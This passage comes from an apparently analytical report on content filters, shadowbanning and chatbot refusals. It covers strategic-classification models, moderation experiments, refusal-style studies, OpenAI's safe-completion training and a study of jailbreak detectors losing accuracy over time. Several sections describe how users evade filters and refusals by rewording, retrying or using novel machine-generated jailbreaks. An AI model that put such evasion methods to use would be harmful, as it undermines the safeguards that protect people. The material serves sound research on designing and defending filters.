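The most direct estimate comes from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American organisation that works on civil rights and technology. It found that 9.2% of US social media users suspected they had been shadowbanned in the past year, according to MediaPost's *Almost 10% Of Social Media Users Suspect They Were Shadowbanned*. The figure was highest for Facebook (8.1%), followed by Twitter (4.1%), Instagram (3.8%) and TikTok (3.2%). *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech’s Big Problem* reports that Facebook's parent company, Meta, holds a patent on showing a blocked comment only to the person who wrote it, but a spokesperson said that the company's patents do not necessarily cover technology it uses.

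According to the questionnaire, Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Social Media Shadowbanning Survey* (2022), the 9.2% includes both people who had "known" that a platform was hiding their posts without telling them and people who could not be sure but "had a feeling or suspected" it. Including people who only suspected it raises the estimate. The options described posts "blocked from public view or from other users' feeds", which lowers the estimate because someone who thought a platform had only ranked their posts lower might not have chosen either.

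Built In's *What Is a Shadowban and Why Does It Matter?* says that 274 of the 1,205 people in the same survey, or 23%, believed they had been shadowbanned. That percentage doesn't measure how common the belief is, because the questionnaire set a target of 300 such people, presumably to have enough of them to analyse. The survey also excluded people aged 70 or over and people who visited social media less than a few times a week.

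In *New CDT research on "Shadowbanning"*, CDT's research director, Thakur, adds that people who believed they had been shadowbanned were disproportionately male, Republican, Hispanic or non-cisgender. They most often blamed their political views (39%) or their positions on social issues (29%). Haimson and colleagues found the same pattern for removals among Republicans and non-cisgender people, two groups that often disagree about politics.

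Many more people believe that platforms censor somebody than believe a platform has hidden their own posts. Pew Research Center (2020) found that 73% of American adults thought it very or somewhat likely that social media sites intentionally censor political viewpoints they find objectionable. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, the figure was 90%. Most of the adults who thought this likely therefore can't have been reporting their own experience.

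CDT wrote its questionnaire in November 2021. Since then, Meta has limited political content and lifted the limits, and TikTok's American service has changed hands amid accusations of censorship, so the share may have changed considerably. Verasight's *Among TikTok users, many call its rules moderately strict* (2026) reports a more recent survey on a different question, how strict people find TikTok's rules and social norms. It covered 504 American adults and was published in May 2026, four months after the failed uploads of January. About 37% did not use TikTok. Of those who did, about a third called the rules and norms moderately strict, and about a fifth called them very or extremely strict. Anyone who had deleted the app in protest would have counted as a non-user. A person can also find TikTok's rules lax and still think that it shows their videos to few people.

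### Which figures can be compared

| Source | Population | Question | Answer | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and Ebert | UK weekly chatbot users | Ever tried to get past a refusal? | 28% of 834, or 25% of 906 | June–July 2024 |
| Ungless and colleagues | UK adults who have posted on TikTok | Ever had content removed? Suppressed? | 12.8%; 14.1% | 2023–24 |
| Haimson and colleagues | US adults, with some groups oversampled | Lost content or an account in the past year, for reasons you disagreed with? | 29%; 12% | Published 2021 |
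| Center for Democracy & Technology | US social media users under 70 | Known or suspected hidden blocking in the past year? | 9.2% | Questionnaire of November 2021 |
| Pew Research Center | US adults | Do sites probably censor political views? | 73% | 2020 |
| Verasight | US adults | How strict are TikTok's rules and norms? | 13% very or extremely strict | May 2026 |

The 9.2% and the 14.1% don't show that belief in shadowbans is growing, or that it is more common in Britain, because the surveys differed in three ways that would all push the British figure up. The American survey covered a single year and included people who rarely or never post, and so have little for a platform to hide. The British one covered any time in the past, included only people who had posted, and suggested low views as a sign of suppression.

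The two figures for removals, 29% and 12.8%, differ for similar reasons. The American figure covers every platform and comes from a sample with a large share of people from groups that report many removals, though it excludes removals that people accepted. The chatbot figure isn't comparable to any of the others because it measures how people responded to a visible refusal rather than what they believed about hidden filters.

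Comparisons within a survey are more reliable, because everyone answered the same question at the same time. For example, the gap between transgender and cisgender respondents in Haimson and colleagues' survey is more reliable than either percentage alone. But all three academic surveys recruited mainly through Prolific, whose members spend enough time online to take paid surveys and may encounter more filters than other people do.

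The table has no estimate of how many people use algospeak. Zhao found altered words in 15% of a set of Chinese film recaps, but that is a share of videos by professional channels, not of people. A survey could ask people whether they had changed a word in the past month because they thought a platform would penalise it. It would also need to ask whether they had changed words for other reasons, such as habit.

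## Formal models of people adapting to a rule they cannot see

Researchers can use surveys to count the people who try to get past a filter, but not to measure how their rewording affects the filter's accuracy. Computer scientists study that effect with mathematical models. They choose a rule, assume that people respond to it in their own interest, and work out who passes. The models are much simpler than any real platform, but they make it easier to compare how well the same rule works when people know it and when they have to guess.

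### When everyone knows the rule

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, set out the basic model, a game with two moves. An organisation publishes a classifier. Each person, who starts with some features x, may then change them to x′ at a cost. People choose the x′ that leaves them with the most:

value of the result at x′ − cost of changing x to x′

Passing is worth 1 and failing is worth −1, so people who would otherwise fail make a change that gets them through if the effort or expense comes to less than 2. The organisation wants its decision to fit x, what the person was like before the change, because the change can be misleading. For example, the number of books in a home predicts how well a child does at school, but parents who know a school counts books can fill an attic with unread ones.

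The school can allow for this by requiring more books. If it wants families with 100 books, and every family can afford 50 extra, it can require 150. But families who already had 100 must then buy 50 they don't need.

Hardt and colleagues proved that an organisation can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule when the cost function for people's changes has a fairly simple form. For general cost functions, even coming close to the best rule is computationally intractable. They tried the method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where to look harmless spammers have to give up something valuable, such as a link to malware. Their classifier did better than a standard one once they allowed for even a little gaming.

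They designed the model for public rules because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from results. "Secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem," they wrote, though they accepted that some classifiers might need secrecy.

### A filter with a secret limit

Suppose a filter gives each post a risk score and blocks every post that scores above 6. Getting through is worth 1 to someone with a harmless post and 3 to a determined person with a harmful one. Users can reword a post to lower its score, but the effort and lost clarity subtract 0.5 from that value for each point removed. Of every 100 posts, 80 are harmless and score 5, 5 are harmless and score 7, and 15 are harmful and score 9.

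If authors know the limit, those with harmless posts at 7 take off one point and the determined authors take off three. Both groups get through, so the filter makes 15 mistakes, all false negatives. A stricter public limit would not help, because the company would have to lower it to 3 before the determined authors gave up, and by then those with the 80 harmless posts at 5 would have given up too.

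Now suppose that the company keeps the limit secret and authors act on a rumour.

| Limit that authors believe in | 80 harmless posts at 5 | 5 harmless posts at 7 | 15 harmful posts at 9 | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (correct) | Pass unchanged | Pass after 1 point of rewording | Pass after 3 points | 15 |
| 4 | Pass after 1 needless point | Authors give up | Pass after 5 points | 20 |
| 8 | Pass unchanged | Filter blocks them unchanged | Filter blocks them after 1 point | 5 |

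If people believe the rumour that the limit is 4, those with harmless posts at 7 give up, because rewording by three points takes more effort than getting through is worth to them, though one point would have been enough. The determined authors do the extra rewording and get through. If people believe the rumour that the limit is 8, the determined authors change too little and are blocked, but so are the harmless posts at 7, whose authors think they are safe.

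### The price of opacity

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, gave the cost of such misunderstandings its name. Write f for the rule in force, g for the rule people believe in, and err(f, g) for the share of cases that f gets wrong after people have adapted to g. Then

price of opacity = err(f, g) − err(f, f)

In the example, secrecy raises the filter's error rate from 15% to 20% when the rumour is 4, but lowers it from 15% to 5% when the rumour is 8.

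If the rule stays the same, a wrong belief about it can only cause more people to be blocked, because people who know the rule already get through whenever it is worth the effort. Secrecy therefore adds errors if the additional people blocked are mostly harmless, and removes errors if they are mostly the people the filter was meant to stop. Determined people probably work harder to learn the rule, as the most persistent jailbreakers do, which would make secrecy more likely to add errors.

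Ghalme and colleagues prove that the price of opacity is positive whenever the share of people whose result changes is more than twice err(f, f), the error rate under a public rule. Each changed result either corrects a mistake or creates one. Secrecy cannot correct more mistakes than the public rule makes, so if more than twice that many results change, most of the changes must be new mistakes. The price can also be positive when this condition fails, as with the rumour of 4, which changes only 5 results in 100, far below the threshold of 30.

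Small misunderstandings can have large effects because people who adapt change their posts only as much as they think they must, which leaves many posts just inside the limit they believe in. Suppose a filter blocks posts that score above 6, but rumour puts the limit at 6.1. The mistake matters only for posts scoring between 6 and 6.1, but everyone who rewords a post stops at 6.1, so the filter blocks all the reworded posts. A rumour of 5.9 does much less damage, since it deters only the few people who would make the effort to reach 6 but not 5.9.

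Ghalme and colleagues studied the "price of opacity", the extra error a classifier makes when its rule is hidden instead of published. They used 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper to simulate how applicants would adapt, with each applicant guessing the rule from other applicants' features and results. Hiding the rule increased error by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few examples, and still by about 4 points when each saw 4,096. In another simulation, with two overlapping groups of people, hiding the rule reduced error, and continued to do so as people learned more. Most of this research simulates behaviour, although a field experiment in Kenya has tested disclosure on real people.

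One simulated applicant would have got her loan without changing her application, but she changed it because the lender had refused most of her contacts. The price of opacity leaves out her wasted effort because the decision to grant the loan was correct. In the filter example, the harmless authors' total effort on rewording is 2.5 if they know the limit and 40 if they believe the rumour that it is 4.

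*Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2025) measures how far authors depart from what they wanted to say. In the model, authors shift their posts towards a harmful trend to get attention, and a filter limits how far they go. The researchers prove that a filter never increases this distortion, but they assume that everyone knows the rule, which excludes people who misapply it, as some of the film narrators in Zhao's study seem to have done.

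In their comparison, Ghalme and colleagues also assume that the company doesn't adjust its rule to the rumour. If the company knew that authors believed in a limit of 4, it could raise the real limit to 7 and let through the harmless posts whose authors saw no point in rewording them. The researchers show that a company can learn a good rule and keep it secret if it can predict people's guesses. But a company that hides its rule usually doesn't know what people believe about it, which is a practical reason to ask users for their theories.

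### Groups that hear different things

People do not all have the same information about a hidden rule. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021) models two groups whose members see only how the rule has scored their own peers. A group can learn how a feature affects the score if its members differ on that feature, but not if they all share it. For instance, if every sex educator in a circle uses the same anatomical term, they cannot tell from one another's results whether the term reduces their views.

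In the model, people put effort only into features they understand, so two groups with equal means can improve by very different amounts. When the researchers applied the model to a standard set of census records, the gap was 0.15 between younger and older people and 0.66 between people from Western countries and everyone else. The largest possible gap is 1. These figures also come from simulated behaviour.

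Unequal information left a group worse off than before only if the groups also differed in which changes they found hard to make. This result may not hold for filters, because Bechavod and colleagues study genuine improvement, such as becoming a better borrower, and an organisation that wants everyone to improve. But people learn about the rule in the same way in both settings, and Ghalme and colleagues also found that applicants with few contacts were more likely to lose loans they deserved.

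In *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025), everyone gets a noisy hint about how much each feature counts. Suppose there is one feature with true weight θ, the noise has variance σ², and making a change of size d takes ad²/2 in effort. People who take the hint at face value then have an average net gain of (θ² − σ²)/2a. If σ² is larger than θ², they would do better to ignore the hint. In that case, they lose more when a is small, because people who find changes easy make bigger ones. A creator who is fluent in coded spelling could therefore waste more effort on an inaccurate list of banned words than one who finds it difficult.

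People who weigh a hint about the rule against what they already believed are less easily misled. Among them, the gap between those who find changes easy and those who find them hard is often smallest when the organisation reveals only part of the rule.

### Revealing part of the rule

In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) consider a company that publishes several possible rules and privately picks one. They assume people are cautious and make a change only if it would let them pass under every published rule. Their example is an employer who announces that a coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. Candidates who are good at only one must prepare for both, which many will find too much effort, while candidates who are good at both don't need to do anything.

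In a simulation built to show the effect, accuracy rose from 88.4% with one public rule to 94.5% with two possible rules and 99.2% with three. In a test that combined real employment records with simulated behaviour, accuracy stopped improving at an intermediate amount of ambiguity.

Hiding only the limit helps less. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that it has the same effect as making changes harder. In the filter example, authors who knew only that the limit was between 4 and 8 would aim for 4 to be safe, and the filter would make the same 20 mistakes as under that rumour.

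On these assumptions, a company that wanted to withhold some information would therefore do better to be vague about which features count. But this vagueness can exhaust harmless users. People who guard against every possible rule behave much like the TikTok creators who kept lists of hundreds of words to avoid.

Full disclosure may not remove every misunderstanding either. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, report user studies suggesting that people misjudge how much weight a classifier gives each feature. Their analysis shows that these mistakes can help or harm the company using the classifier.

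### Why false theories last

The applicants in Ghalme and colleagues' simulations guess better as they see more results, but creators can see hundreds of results and still hold a false theory, because most harmless posts do well whether or not a word is disguised. If 90% do, 90% of the people who disguise a word will see a result that seems to confirm their theory, and the rest can decide that they should have disguised another word too.

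The success of disguised posts may be no evidence that the platform penalises the word being disguised. A creator might be considering two theories. In the first, the platform ignores the word, and 90% of posts do well whether or not the word is disguised. In the second, the platform penalises the word, and 90% of posts do well with a disguise but only 20% without one. A disguised post has a 90% chance of doing well under both theories, so the creator can't learn which is right from disguised posts alone, however many they make.

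A plain post would be far more informative, because it is 4.5 times as likely to do well if the platform ignores the word. A creator who was 80% sure of the penalty would be only 47% sure after one plain post did well, and 16% sure after two.

But the creator has little reason to try the plain post. Given the creator's beliefs, it has only a 34% chance of doing well, and the video may have taken a day to make, while disguising the word takes a second. People gain less from learning that a workaround is unnecessary when it takes less effort.

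Weak penalties are even harder to rule out. A creator would need about 200 disguised posts and 200 plain ones to reliably detect a penalty that lowered the success rate from 90% to 80%. Members of a community could pool their results, but if they all use the disguise, they have no plain posts for comparison.

### How real filters differ from the models

In the simplest models, people submit once, under a fixed rule, and get a clear answer. Creators can't be sure whether a platform has demoted their posts, so they would learn more slowly than the simulated loan applicants.

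Real filters can also treat identical posts differently, whether by design or because different moderators review them. In principle, randomness can make a filter more accurate. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, prove that the best randomised rule is always at least as accurate as the best fixed rule, and sometimes more accurate. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) explains that randomness can discourage manipulation by reducing what people gain from it.

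Suppose the filter in the example let through every post that scored 5 or less, and each further point reduced a post's chance of getting through by one-sixth. A determined author who removed a point would gain one-sixth of 3, or 0.5, which exactly equals the effort of removing it. Rewording would therefore bring no net benefit, and the filter would make about 7 mistakes per 100 posts instead of 15, even if the company published the odds. But some harmless posts would be blocked by chance, and their authors might well invent a reason.

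This benefit depends on people having only one try. A harmful post at 9 would have a one in three chance of getting through on each upload, so an author who uploaded it five times would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Retries also undermine secrecy, because determined authors who believed the rumour of 8 could take off another point after each block and would get through on the third attempt.

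Some filters also show people what to change. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) reports that the gaming platform's chat filter often masks only part of a message, and that users adapt their language to get past it. The study focused on users with at least seven masked messages, so its findings describe persistent users better than typical ones.

A company can discourage retries by punishing them. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds inspections and penalties to the basic model. People stop faking a feature when the chance of detection, multiplied by what they stand to lose, is at least as large as their gain from faking.

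In the example, suppose the limit is public, and reviewers who catch a disguised post block it and impose a penalty worth 2. A determined author gains 1.5 from rewording and stands to lose 5, the value of the post plus the penalty, so a 30% chance of detection is enough to deter them. A harmless author at 7 gains 0.5 and stands to lose 3, so 17% is enough. If reviewers treat all disguises alike, the penalty will deter the harmless authors first.

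Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also model inspectors who sometimes wrongly accuse honest people, so more inspection is not always better. A company that isn't harmed by false accusations will prefer rare inspections with severe penalties, but society would be better off with more frequent inspections and milder penalties. A gentler option is to let the classifier decline to decide when it is unsure. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) finds that this can also make manipulation harder.

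Filters also change, as Claude Fable 5's block on biology questions did, so people may be adapting to an old version. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) model a company that is still learning the right rule from its mistakes. People cannot see the current version, so they respond to an average of past versions, weighted so that each counts γ times as much as the one after it. In the worst cases, hiding the current version multiplies the company's mistakes either by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9, or by the number of different originals that people can turn into the same altered version.

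That second number matters because misinformed people change their posts even when doing so can't help them. The company then sees the altered post without knowing the original, so it learns less from each mistake. These are worst-case results, and an ordinary platform might lose much less. In *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026), people instead know which hidden constraints are possible and revise their beliefs about the true one as they interact with the system.

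The models also assume that people who see no point in changing their features will still submit them unchanged, which matters more for speech than for loans. If a rumour put the filter's limit at 2, rewording would take too much effort for everyone in the example. If they all posted anyway, the filter would let through the 80 harmless posts at 5 and block the rest, making only 5 mistakes. But if they kept quiet, all 85 harmless posts would be lost. The man who stopped posting photographs of his surgery on Facebook did this, and a model that ignores this response makes secrecy look better than it is.

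Most of these models also assume that the company wants its filter to be accurate. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that organisations can use the fear of gaming to hide bias or poor work. They propose that large differences in error rates between groups, or a large imbalance between kinds of error, should create a rebuttable presumption in favour of further disclosure. Publishing error rates would not show anyone how to get past the filter. Cofone and Strandburg also do not count using information to avoid an unjustified refusal as gaming, so by their definition the harmless author who lowers a post's score from 7 to 6 is not gaming the filter.

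## Experiments on notices, refusals, secrecy and updating

Formal models usually treat secrecy as a single choice between publishing a rule and hiding it. Real companies also decide whether to tell people that a filter acted, whether to say which rule applied, how much to reveal about detection, and how often to update the filter. For example, a platform can tell the nurse that it removed her video under its nudity rule without telling her which frame raised the score.

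Researchers have tested some of these decisions in randomised trials, but much of the evidence comes from observational studies. In those studies, moderators or platforms chose whom to treat differently, and their reasons may explain part of the result.

### Telling people that a filter acted

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* summarises a study that compared silently hiding Facebook comments with removing them. Facebook's software scored how likely each comment was to break the rules, and the company hid some comments and removed others depending on the score. Facebook notified commenters only if it removed their comment. Removal made them less likely to post similar comments later, while silent hiding had no significant effect. This was a quasi-experiment, in which researchers look for a comparison that resembles random assignment. Because the notice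 always came with a removal, the study can't separate the effects of the two.

The Nextdoor trials were fully randomised, with 100,000 users in each. In the 2022 trial, the filter could hide a comment only after a member had reported it. Many people had already read it by then, so views of offensive comments fell by only 12%. In the trial that began in November 2023, software scored posts as soon as people wrote them, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Neither filter had a detectable effect on how often people visited Nextdoor, how much they posted or how many offensive posts they wrote.

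These results don't show how people react when a platform secretly hides their posts, because Nextdoor randomised viewers rather than authors. It hid an offensive post from viewers in the test group and showed it to viewers in the control group, whichever group the author belonged to. The trials therefore show how people behave when they see less offensive content.

To find that out, a platform would have to demote randomly chosen authors without telling them. This would probably be illegal in the European Union. Since February 2024, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act has required hosting services, which store what users post, to give a clear and specific statement of reasons when they restrict a user's content or account. The duty covers demotion and lost advertising income as well as removal and suspension. The company must explain what it did, which facts it relied on, which law or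 term of service the content broke and why, and how the user can challenge the decision. It doesn't have to send a statement for deceptive, high-volume commercial content, or to users whose electronic contact details it lacks.

Article 17 also requires companies to say whether they used automated means to find the content or decide the case, but not to explain how the software recognised the post. The article was written with posts in mind, and it probably would not have required OpenAI to explain the switches behind the ChatGPT router dispute.

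### Saying which rule applied

The best-known evidence on explanations is observational. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) examined what moderators told Reddit users about removals and what those users did afterwards, using a sample of 32 million posts. Users who received an explanation had lower odds of having a later post removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

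The result for bots matters because explanations take time. In *Transparency in moderation really matters*, an online discussion of the study by people who run web forums, one moderator objected that writing to users and checking whether they had corrected their posts was too much work. A bot could at least send the explanation. Another participant thought a label such as "inappropriate" gave people too little information.

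Other studies of Reddit had similar results. Jhaver and colleagues surveyed people whose posts had been removed and found that those who received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again. The University of Florida's Warrington College of Business describes a study of about 10,000 users in which removal was associated with fewer later violations, especially when moderators gave reasons. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023), a quasi-experiment with 85.5 million posts from two Reddit communities, reports that people who saw explanations addressed to others also later posted more.

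Moderators may be more likely to write explanations for people who seem willing to learn, which would make the explanations look more effective than they are. A drop in later removals is also hard to interpret, since people may have started to follow the rule or learned to evade the filter.

In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) analysed 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025 and estimated how likely each user was to have complied. A user counted as compliant if they neither cut their posting drastically nor kept losing posts at an unusually high rate. Someone who disguised a forbidden word and never got caught would therefore count as compliant. The researchers acknowledge that continued posting may reflect "genuine norm compliance or strategic circumvention".

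With that caveat, Zhou and colleagues found that users complied most after messages from bots and were most likely to cut back sharply after messages from an anonymous team account. Longer explanations and direct personal address were associated with less resistance in routine cases but could backfire after serious violations. The data include only people who received a message, so the study can't compare messages with silent removal.

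A newer study, *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024), reports a randomized trial of a Reddit feature that checks a post against a community's rules while the user is writing it. In r/AskReddit, for instance, every title must end with a question mark, and the feature can tell the user this and block the post until the title complies. The trial covered 97,616 people who began a post in one of 33 communities that had volunteered. In one part of the design, the researchers randomly assigned people to write with or without the feature and followed each person for 28 days.

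People with the feature submitted 13% fewer posts, yet 5.8% more of their posts were still up after three days. AutoModerator, the software that Reddit communities use to remove posts automatically, removed 34.9% fewer posts. Their posts also drew more comments and upvotes. People were not more active in the community afterwards, so the benefit seems to have been limited to the posts themselves.

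The trial also provides rare evidence of workarounds. Human moderators removed about the same number of posts from each group, although the group with the feature had submitted fewer. Among people who still posted, removals by moderators were 17.7% higher with the feature, which Horta Ribeiro and colleagues attribute partly to people getting around the rules. A user who learns that a keyword is blocking a draft can replace the word and submit the same forbidden question.

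A more innocent explanation is that moderators found other problems in some of these posts, which AutoModerator would otherwise have removed before anyone read them. The comparison is also no longer fully randomised, because the feature influenced who went on to post. Even so, the trial shows both effects a designer should expect. Many people corrected an honest mistake, and some probably changed only what the software could detect.

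Breaking most of these community rules also does little harm compared with threats or fraud. An earlier randomised trial on Twitter, which the Nextdoor researchers cite, did concern harmful speech. When Twitter asked people to reconsider an offensive reply before sending it, they sent fewer such replies and wrote fewer offensive tweets later.

### How a chatbot refuses

A chatbot's refusal is itself a notice, and it can take many forms. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several in a randomised experiment with 480 adults in the United States. Each participant read eight requests and played the person making them, four times with a harmless motive and four times with a malicious one. The wording of a request was the same for either motive. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people.

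The participant then saw a reply the researchers had prepared with GPT-4o. It was a full answer, a direct refusal, a refusal with a reason, an offer to discuss something safer, or a partial answer with general information but no useful specifics. Participants rated each reply on seven-point scales, which produced 3,840 sets of ratings.

The form of the reply influenced ratings of its ethical appropriateness far more than the user's intent did. Form accounted for about 22% of the variation in these ratings (eta squared = 0.219), while intent accounted for 0.04% (eta squared = 0.0004). These figures do not apply to satisfaction or the other ratings.

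The table shows how far each kind of refusal fell below or rose above a full answer, in points on the seven-point scale.

| Reply | Appropriate | Satisfying | Transparent | Frustrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −2.36 | −3.45 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with a reason | −1.45 | −2.68 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Offer of a safer topic | −1.71 | −2.74 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Partial answer | −0.62 | −1.41 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

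The tiny figure for intent is an average across replies, and the effect differed between them. Zheng and colleagues' published coefficients imply that participants rated a direct refusal about 1.1 points more appropriate when playing someone malicious than when playing someone harmless, and a full answer about 0.3 points less appropriate. People did distinguish a deserved refusal from a mistaken one, so the small average doesn't justify a company giving up on telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

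Participants liked the partial answer much better than any other refusal, and rated it at least as transparent as a refusal that gave its reason, because they could not see what the chatbot had left out. The researchers defined a partial answer as a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, and never says that it is withholding anything. A dog owner who received such an answer about painkillers might be satisfied with it and still not know which ones to keep away from the dog.

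OpenAI has developed a training method that also favours partial help. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) starts with a weakness that let users get around refusals by rewording their requests. OpenAI's o3 model answered a technical question about igniting fireworks but refused a slightly blunter version that asked for the same information. The model had been trained to judge what the user seemed to intend.

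The newer method judges the reply instead. During training, one score between 0 and 1 measures how safe a reply is and another measures how helpful it is, and the model's reward is the two multiplied together:

reward = helpfulness × safety

In an invented example, a complete but dangerous answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A reply that leaves out the dangerous details but offers a useful alternative might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to help as far as it safely can. A clear, well-reasoned refusal also raises the helpfulness score, so the model can admit what it leaves out of a safe reply. In the researchers' main example, GPT-5 first says that it can't give the details, then suggests other ways to help.

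To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers compared the replies to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts without knowing which version had written which. They judged 90% of the new version's replies safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse, and found the new version more helpful in 53% of the comparisons and the old one in 30%. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, but those models also differed in other ways. In the controlled test, the new version gave slightly more unsafe replies to malicious requests about illegal activity, according to automated grading, although its unsafe replies were generally less harmful.

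This controlled experiment tested models from 2025 and did not involve users. In principle, the method should make rewording less useful, because even a harmless-sounding request shouldn't produce dangerous details. But the policy also requires the model to refuse if the user states a clear intent to do harm, even when the information would otherwise be allowed, so a malicious user still gains something by not stating their purpose.

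In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (August 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues describe how more recent models refuse. They sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and used GPT-5.5 to classify the 3,200 results, after checking its labels against human ones. About 77% of the results were refusals, meaning replies that did not do what the user had asked. Of these, 39% gave some substantive alternative help, as OpenAI's method encourages.

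Models cited their own policies or guidelines in only 6% of refusals. They gave ethical or legal grounds, such as the harm the request could cause, in 70% and no reason in 23%. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 4% or fewer.

Li and colleagues cite Zappavigna (2026) as observing that moralising refusals explicitly present the user's request as improper. That may suit a request for help with violence. But if the filter has misread a harmless question, the user is accused as well as refused, and gets no hint that a company rule might be at fault. Even in replies about suicide and self-harm, which were the most sympathetic, about 40% of refusals criticised the request. All the test requests were harmful, so the study does not show how often models moralise when they misread a harmless one.

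None of these refusal studies measured whether people later tried a workaround. Zheng and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to keep using the chatbot, but each exchange ended after one reply. Li and colleagues suggest that the reason a model gives may influence whether users rephrase the request, but say they did not test this. Grosse and Ebert surveyed people about attempts to get past a refusal, but did not compare kinds of refusal. The Post Guidance trial came closer to measuring workarounds, but did not include a survey of people's satisfaction.

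It isn't obvious which reply would lead to the fewest attempts. A partial answer might give harmless users all they need, or stop them from trying again only because they don't realise that something is missing. It might also encourage a determined user by showing that the model has information on the subject. To find out, a company could randomly assign the form of its refusals, then count how many people reword the request, how many succeed and how many are satisfied.

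### Revealing how detection works

A company that names a rule may still want to hide how it detects violations. The best field evidence on this choice comes from lending. Digital lenders in Kenya decide whether to lend to people based on how they use their phones, and borrowers who learn what counts can change their habits. Some people already act on guesses about what counts. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, qualifying for a larger loan was one of the top five reasons people gave for saving money in digital accounts.

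Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight ran a randomised experiment in Kenya for *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). They scored people on their phone use, paid them according to the score and told some of them how the scoring rule worked. People changed their phone use in the direction the rule rewarded. Companies fear that disclosure will lead to this kind of adaptation.

The researchers then compared scoring rules from standard machine learning with rules designed to allow for such changes. Standard methods give the most weight to whatever best predicted outcomes in past data. The researchers' method also accounts for how hard each behaviour is to change. In the experiment, its rules performed substantially better than the standard ones.

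Suppose the number of texts people send predicts their income slightly better than the number of different people who call them. A lender using an ordinary rule would rely mainly on texts. But anyone can send more texts, while getting more people to call is harder. If everyone sent the same number of extra texts, the lender could subtract them. In practice, some people will send many more and others none, so the lender can no longer tell from texts who is richer. The better rule gives more weight to incoming calls, even though it would have been slightly less accurate before anyone adapted.

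Such a method needs good estimates of how hard each change is for people to make. In simulations, it beat the alternatives when the researchers knew how hard the changes were, and it could still do so when some of their estimates were wrong. A company that can't make these estimates may gain much less.

The experiment suggests that disclosure weakens a filter most when the filter relies on signs that are easy to change, such as particular spellings. OpenAI's method avoids part of this problem by judging the information in the reply, which a user can't change just by making the request sound more innocent.

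The Kenyan experiment did not test speech filters, however. Participants wanted a payment, while someone seeking help committing a serious crime may put in far more effort. The experiment also didn't directly measure how much clearer rules would help people whom a filter wrongly blocks. It helps in assessing the drawbacks of opacity mainly by showing that part of the drawbacks of openness comes from poor design, which a company can correct without hiding the rule.

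### Updating the filter

A filter that works well today will miss more jailbreaks as people change their methods. *JailbreaksOverTime* measured this decline by running jailbreak detectors, in date order, on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless messages from February to December 2023. It was a computer experiment on old data, so it did not randomise live users.

A detector trained only on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Over the whole test, it missed about 4%. When the researchers retrained it every week, it missed 0.3%. All these figures are for a false positive rate of 0.1%, which means the detector flagged one harmless message in a thousand.

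The weekly retraining needed no new human labels. Each week, the detector classified the latest messages and then trained on its own classifications as if they were correct. This worked because most new jailbreaks resembled older ones, so the detector could still recognise them and learn from them the new phrases it would meet the following week. Retraining with correct labels for every message worked no better.

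When the self-trained detector started with one week of labelled examples instead of a month, it could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At a rate of 0.3%, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% when the researchers supplied the correct labels.

Unfamiliar attacks were a bigger problem. The researchers tried two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak that were not in the training data. The self-trained detector caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other, counting only jailbreaks that produced harmful replies. A second system tested whether a suspected jailbreak also got the model to answer other harmful requests, rather than judging its wording. It caught 51% and 79%, but wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary messages, ten times the self-trained detector's rate.

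The researchers had no record of how often people used each jailbreak, so they simulated most of the mix of attacks. For 3,000 of the attacks, they used archived votes from the JailbreakChat website. They assumed that half of users chose prompts in proportion to their total votes, as a newcomer might, and the other half followed prompts whose votes were rising fastest. Real users may have abandoned failed prompts faster than these votes suggest. The researchers also assumed that attackers did not adapt to the detector. So the results show that regular updates can keep up with gradual changes in what a community shares, but not that they would stop someone who tests each new version.

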